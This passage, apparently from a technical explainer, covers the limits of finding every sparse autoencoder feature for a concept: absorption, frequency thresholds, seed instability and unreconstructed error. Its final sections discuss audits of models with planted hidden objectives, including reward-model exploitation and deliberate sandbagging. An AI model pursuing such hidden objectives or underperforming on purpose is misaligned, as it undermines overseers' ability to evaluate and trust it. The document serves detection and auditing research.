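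| Label search | Features with an accurate label | The television feature whose label says it fires on the word "on" |

Using several methods helps because they miss different features. The overlap between two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many features both missed. Suppose prompts find 20 features for a concept, a neighbour search finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The prompts found two thirds of what the neighbour search found. If they found the same share of all the relevant features, there are 30 in total. The two searches together found 25 of them, which leaves 5 that neither found.

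Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The estimate is too low if some features are hard to find by either method. Mislabeled features are one example, because the searcher uses labels to sort both lists.

### Reading every label

A dictionary is finite, so a language model could read the labels of all its features. At 20 tokens per label, the labels for the 12 million alive features in Sonnet's largest dictionary come to 240 million tokens. Someone with enough money can therefore search exhaustively in one sense, by examining every alive feature, at least through its label.

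That still does not find every relevant feature. Even if only 1% of the labels were wrong, 120,000 features would be mislabeled, and far more than 1% of the Gemma Scope labels reviewed by hand had faults. Switching to the AI agent's labels would cost at least $4.7 million, and those labels scored no better than Delphi's.

Relevance is also a matter of degree. A language model asked to list every feature for the Golden Gate Bridge must decide whether to include features for landmarks, the word "bridge" and San Francisco phone numbers. Two careful readers could decide differently, so "every feature tied to the concept" isn't a well-defined set until someone states a rule for what to include.

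A more serious problem is that some features represent a concept that a reader would have no reason to suspect from the text that activates them. This would be true even if every label were accurate and the rule were clear.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption, where a narrower feature fires in place of a general one, produces such features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *A is for Absorption* by studying how SAEs represent the first letter of a word. They chose first letters because the right answer is always clear.

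The team gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan" beginning with T, and had it name the first letter of another word. They took the activations at that word's token and trained one linear probe per letter on 80% of the words. Then they looked for the SAE feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to each probe. For every letter, one feature or a few stood out clearly. The team repeated this for all the Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and tested the results on the remaining 20% of the words.

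No dictionary did as well as the probes. Dictionaries with few active features per token tended to have first-letter features that were right when they fired but missed many words. In dictionaries with many active features, the first-letter features tended to catch more of the words but were wrong more often when they fired.

Feature 6510 in one layer-3 dictionary, for example, looks like a feature for words that begin with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085 fires on "short" and its variants instead.

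Three measurements show that feature 1085 has taken over the job:

- Its vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as 6510 normally does, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.
- Removing it changes the model's answer for "short" far more than removing any other feature does.
- When the team first subtracted the S direction from its vector, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

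Anyone reading the text that activates feature 1085 would label it "the word short". That label is accurate, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the feature to identify the word's first letter as S. Similar features may exist for many other S words. Someone searching for every feature tied to "begins with S" would have to find them all, and neither labels nor a neighbour list would make this easy.

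### Why training causes absorption

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whenever one concept implies another, as "short" implies "begins with S". Let the perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the directions of the general and specific concepts. The activation vector is $\mathbf{g}$ when only the general concept is present and $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$ when both are. The specific concept never occurs alone.

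An SAE can represent this in two ways:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of the general feature | $\mathbf{g}$ | $\mathbf{g}$ |
| Vector of the specific feature | $\mathbf{s}$ | $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$ |
| Encoder of the general feature | $\mathbf{g}$ | $\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}$ |
| Activations on $\mathbf{g}$ (general, specific) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Activations on $\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}$ (general, specific) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

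The solutions with and without absorption both reconstruct every input perfectly. With absorption, when both concepts are present, the general feature's encoder gives $(\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}) \cdot (\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{s}) = 0$, so the general feature does not activate and the specific feature supplies both directions.

If the general concept occurs alone with probability $p$ and together with the specific one with probability $q$, the average total activation is

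$$p + 2q \ \text{ with separate features}, \qquad p + q \ \text{ with absorption}$$

Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption rises from none to full. Their proof assumes a penalty on activations alone, but the penalty Templeton and colleagues use also depends on the length of each decoder direction. The absorbing vector has length √2, so the penalty with absorption is $p + 1.41q$, still lower than the $p + 2q$ without it. With $p$ = 0.20 and $q$ = 0.05, absorption reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.27.

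The team confirmed the effect by training small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature as the table describes, and the two unrelated features were unaffected.

Absorption can also be partial. In another run, the strength of the general concept varied, and its feature behaved like this:

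| Strength of the general concept | Strength of the specific concept | Activation of the general feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 |

Here the general feature fires weakly, correcting what the specific feature supplies. A searcher who ignores activations below a quarter of the maximum would count the general concept as absent in the last three rows, although the concept is nearly as strong there as in the first row.

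### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues count a case as absorption only when the probe classifies the word correctly but none of the main features for that letter activate. One other feature must also have a much larger ablation effect than the rest, and its vector must point at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly identifies as beginning with the letter.

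The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and a smaller number they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. They consider the measured rate an underestimate because their criteria exclude partial absorption and absorption by several features together. Their method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has already moved information about the first letter to a later token.

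All this evidence concerns spelling, an unusual thing for a feature to represent. But the argument about the penalty applies to any common concept with a rarer special case, such as deception and insurance fraud. A deception feature could fail to activate on insurance fraud while a fraud feature supplied the deception direction. Such a gap would be much harder to notice than one in spelling, because nobody has labels for deception as complete as a spelling list.

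A searcher with labelled examples can look for absorption directly by training a probe for the concept, collecting the examples that the probe detects but the candidate feature misses, and ranking the other features active on those examples by attribution. This procedure would probably rank feature 1085 near the top for "short". It can find only cases that the labelled examples include.

### Concepts without a feature of their own

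A dictionary may also have no feature for the concept. To study how often this happens, Templeton and colleagues used the survey procedure described earlier, which relies on the labels of the five most active features.

When asked, Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many areas. Yet the team found features in the 34M dictionary for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, and found none for the other 13 or so. The search procedure can overlook features, so true coverage could be higher. The result is still good evidence that the dictionary lacks features for many things Sonnet can recall, since coverage rose with dictionary size and London has many more streets than boroughs.

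The team then asked what determines whether a concept gets a feature. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose names with one clear meaning and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not.

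The three dictionaries followed the same rule. A concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive features:

$$\text{threshold frequency} \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of alive features}}$$

This puts the threshold at about one mention per million tokens for the 1M dictionary, one per 2.7 million for the 4M and one per 12 million for the 34M. The threshold was similar across the four categories. When the team rescaled each dictionary's results by its number of alive features, the curves roughly coincided. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion alive features, about 80 times as many as the 34M has.

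The rule comes from concrete nouns in one layer of one model, and abstract concepts may behave differently. The count was also imperfect, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. The rule is still a useful check before starting a search, because if a concept is much rarer than the threshold in the SAE's training data, searching by any method will probably find no dedicated feature.

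Whether an SAE learns a feature for a concept may depend on how often the concept appears in the SAE's training data rather than the model's. The team couldn't tell which frequency matters because their SAE data closely resembled Sonnet's pretraining data. The SAE data contained no conversations in the format that Sonnet uses as an assistant, so a concept that Sonnet learned only from such conversations could be common in use and still be too rare in the SAE data to get a feature.

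### Concepts that several features represent together

A model can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be specified by features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" firing together. A searcher could correctly conclude that neither is a feature for New York City, but would be wrong to conclude that the dictionary can't represent it.

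Reading every label doesn't solve this, because the combinations far outnumber the features. Twelve million alive features form about 72 trillion pairs, and a concept might need three or more. A searcher can use labelled examples to find a combination, as in the greedy procedure in the section on ranking, but must first suspect that the concept exists. Concept manifolds, such as the one for colours, raise the same problem.

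### Two dictionaries from the same activations

If an SAE discovered the model's own list of features, training it twice should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

Researchers paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in another to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched by encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this measure, 42% of features were shared between two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% between dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

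In a comparison of nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, on average about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of dictionaries grew, and the curve that fitted best levelled off above zero. Pooling a few more dictionaries would therefore probably still not find every feature.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, with a detection score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 and fired on word fragments, often from foreign words. A search for that kind of citation could therefore succeed in one dictionary and fail in the other, even though both used the same model, data and settings.

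Earlier studies found more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier work on GPT-2, which found more than 90% of features shared, used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. In their own tests, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed better than TopK ones, and agreement fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training.

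### What happens to the features that don't reappear

A feature can fail to reappear because the second dictionary lacks its information or because it divides the same information differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated this with 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each, all trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature $i$ in one dictionary, they computed the share of the other $N = 95$ that contain a similar one:

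$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}$ is the vector of feature $j$ in dictionary $k$. The average was about 0.75, much higher than in the Pythia and Llama tests, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and came from a different model. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between.

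The features that rarely reappeared (the unstable ones) were less important on average. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. The team compensated by removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but the reconstruction and the model's predictions still worsened much less than when they removed the stable ones. The unstable features also responded more to spelling and less to meaning. "Substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for the stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of their labels, compared with 32%.

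Although the individual unstable features changed from run to run, the region of activation space that they covered stayed much the same. A three-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Suppose one run learns three features that point along the axes: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run learns these:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1)$$

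The second run's features also have length one and are perpendicular to one another, so they can describe everything the first three can. But the highest cosine between features from different runs is 0.67, so none of them match under the 0.7 rule.

A concept without its own feature in one dictionary is often still represented there as a mixture of other features. Even a complete list of relevant features would be complete only for one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not provide a universal list of what the model uses.

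When a layer has more than one dictionary available, searching a second is an easy way to find features that the first lacks. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. They are more reproducible, but choosing stable features leaves out the unusual ones that a searcher may be looking for.

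### Tests where the true features are known

Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations built from a known list.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds each activation vector from a few of 3,200 true features, which are random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Three SAE designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in the simpler of two settings. In the other setting, some features occurred more often than others, and every design recovered only the most frequent ones.

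Sonnet's dictionaries explain a similar share of the variance in its activations, at least 65%, so that figure alone can't show that an SAE has found the right features. The comparison is limited because random directions have none of the structure of language, and the labels and steering results for Sonnet are evidence that many of its features are meaningful. But the bias towards frequent features matches what Templeton and colleagues found with chemical elements.

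*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents theoretical and experimental evidence that an SAE fully recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse, meaning that very few are present at a time. The paper also proposes a reweighted SAE, which came closer to the true features when they were less sparse.

Some tests assume that the dictionary will be incomplete. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data for evaluating SAEs, and one version has 16,384 true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains dictionaries of 4,096 features on it and assumes that they learn roughly the first 4,096 true features and miss the other 12,288.

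A dictionary of 4,096 features may track fewer than 4,096 true features, because several SAE features can track the same one. *SynthSAEBench* measures this by matching each SAE feature to its closest true feature, then dividing the number of distinct true features matched by the number of SAE features. If the dictionary scored 0.8, it would track at most 3,277 true features, or 20% of the list.

The design of an SAE also affects which concepts it misses. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE encoder contains an assumption about how concepts are arranged in the model, which biases it towards concepts that fit. The SAE may entirely miss a concept that is arranged differently. Searching a second SAE with a different design, trained on the same model, could therefore turn up features that the first one lacks.

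### What the reconstruction leaves out

Searching the dictionary cannot find what the SAE fails to reconstruct, which for Sonnet is up to about 35% of the variance. Some of this error may have little to do with missing concepts, because the L1 penalty also weakens the activations of features the SAE has learned.

Researchers can study the error by testing how well a linear function of the activations predicts it. The predictable part may be ordinary linear structure that the SAE could have learned but didn't. The rest is harder to explain in terms of features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* makes this comparison for Gemma-2-9B on medical text. The general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries left more linearly predictable error than dictionaries trained only on medical text. The medical dictionaries left less error overall, and a larger share of it was nonlinear.

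A general dictionary can miss features that a specialised one of the same type would find. A searcher interested in one subject may do better to train a modest dictionary on text about it than to keep searching a large general one. Training on such text also makes rare concepts easier to learn, because a drug name that is rare in ordinary text is much more common in medical notes.

A linear probe can test whether the reconstruction error contains information about a concept such as insecure code. The searcher subtracts the reconstruction from the activations, trains the probe on the difference and checks it on new examples. If the probe detects insecure code, the reconstruction is missing part of what the model represents about it. If the probe fails, the error might still contain that information in a nonlinear form.

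When Templeton and colleagues steer a feature, they change only the reconstructed part of the activations and add the error back unchanged. Turning off every known feature for a concept therefore doesn't remove any information about it in the error, which later layers can still use. The researchers also believe that many features are spread across several layers, and that features partly represented in later layers can't be interpreted properly from the middle layer alone.

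### Larger dictionaries

Larger dictionaries help close these gaps for rare concepts, as the boroughs, the chemical elements and the earthquake features suggest.

The computing power needed grows quickly, however. Going from 4 million to 34 million features made the dictionary more than eight times larger but produced only about 4.4 times as many alive features. Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They estimate that finding all of them in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. They have no estimate of the total and would have no way of knowing if they had reached it. They also aren't sure that a complete list is the right way to think about the problem.

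Larger dictionaries also make it harder to find every feature tied to a concept. One feature splits into several, absorption becomes more common, average sensitivity falls, and two training runs produce less similar features. Klotz and colleagues, who found a similar drawback in image models, recommend moderate sizes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports that in GPT-2, the relation between dictionary size and how well the single best feature detects a concept varied across eight datasets.

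Better training could reduce some of these problems. But under the standard sparsity penalty, someone who moves to a larger dictionary should expect to find rarer concepts but also see more absorption, and so need more features for each common concept.

### When one find is enough

Many searchers don't need every feature, because one good feature is enough to steer a model towards a concept or to show that the model represents it. The feature for insecure code made Sonnet write a buffer overflow, and that result holds even if the search missed other features for insecure code.

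Incomplete tools can also help to uncover a model's objective, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues showed in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to behave in whatever way it believed would be rated highly by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They had also taught it about errors in reward models that it could exploit. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included SAE features, prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and analysis of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the model's weights or training data.

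This is encouraging evidence that an audit can succeed even when the dictionary has gaps. But the winning teams had several methods available, so the result doesn't show how much the SAE features contributed. The model they audited also had a hidden objective to find. An auditor investigating a model without one has to decide when to stop looking and how much evidence a failed search provides.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the auditing game to models that deliberately do worse on tests than they could. A developer in that situation often wants to confirm that the model isn't hiding any ability, and a list of features can't confirm that by itself.

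A short calculation shows why a find and a failure need different evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective. The search detects the objective in a share $s$ of the models that have one, and it raises a false alarm in 2% of the models that don't. The probabilities after the search are then

$$\Pr(\text{objective} \mid \text{find}) = \frac{s}{s + 0.02}, \qquad \Pr(\text{objective} \mid \text{no find}) = \frac{1-s}{(1-s) + 0.98}$$

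| Share of hidden objectives that the search detects | Probability of an objective after a find | Probability after no find |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 42% |
| 60% | 97% | 29% |
| 95% | 98% | 5% |

A positive result is convincing even if the search misses most hidden objectives, because the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. The tests in the previous section keep that rate low by checking what the candidate feature responds to and what it does. A failed search is good evidence that there is no hidden objective only if the search rarely misses one, which testing a single candidate cannot establish.

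Finding a feature for deception is weak evidence that a model is deceptive, since any model trained on stories and news will represent deception. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. The auditor needs to show that the feature is active where the model's behaviour would be deceptive and that it affects that behaviour.

A search can fail for many reasons. The prompts may not have triggered the objective, a narrower feature may have absorbed the relevant one, the concept may have been too rare in the SAE's training data, or the auditor may have searched for the wrong concept. In the 2025 audit, the objective concerned what reward models score highly, so an auditor who searched only for "deception" or "seeking power" might have missed it.

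The most direct way to measure how often a search misses is to run it on many models in which someone else has planted a known objective. If the search finds all $n$ planted objectives, its miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. A search that finds 30 out of 30 could therefore still miss up to about 10% of the time. This limit applies only to objectives like the planted ones, which may be easier to find than objectives that a model picks up in training without anyone intending it.
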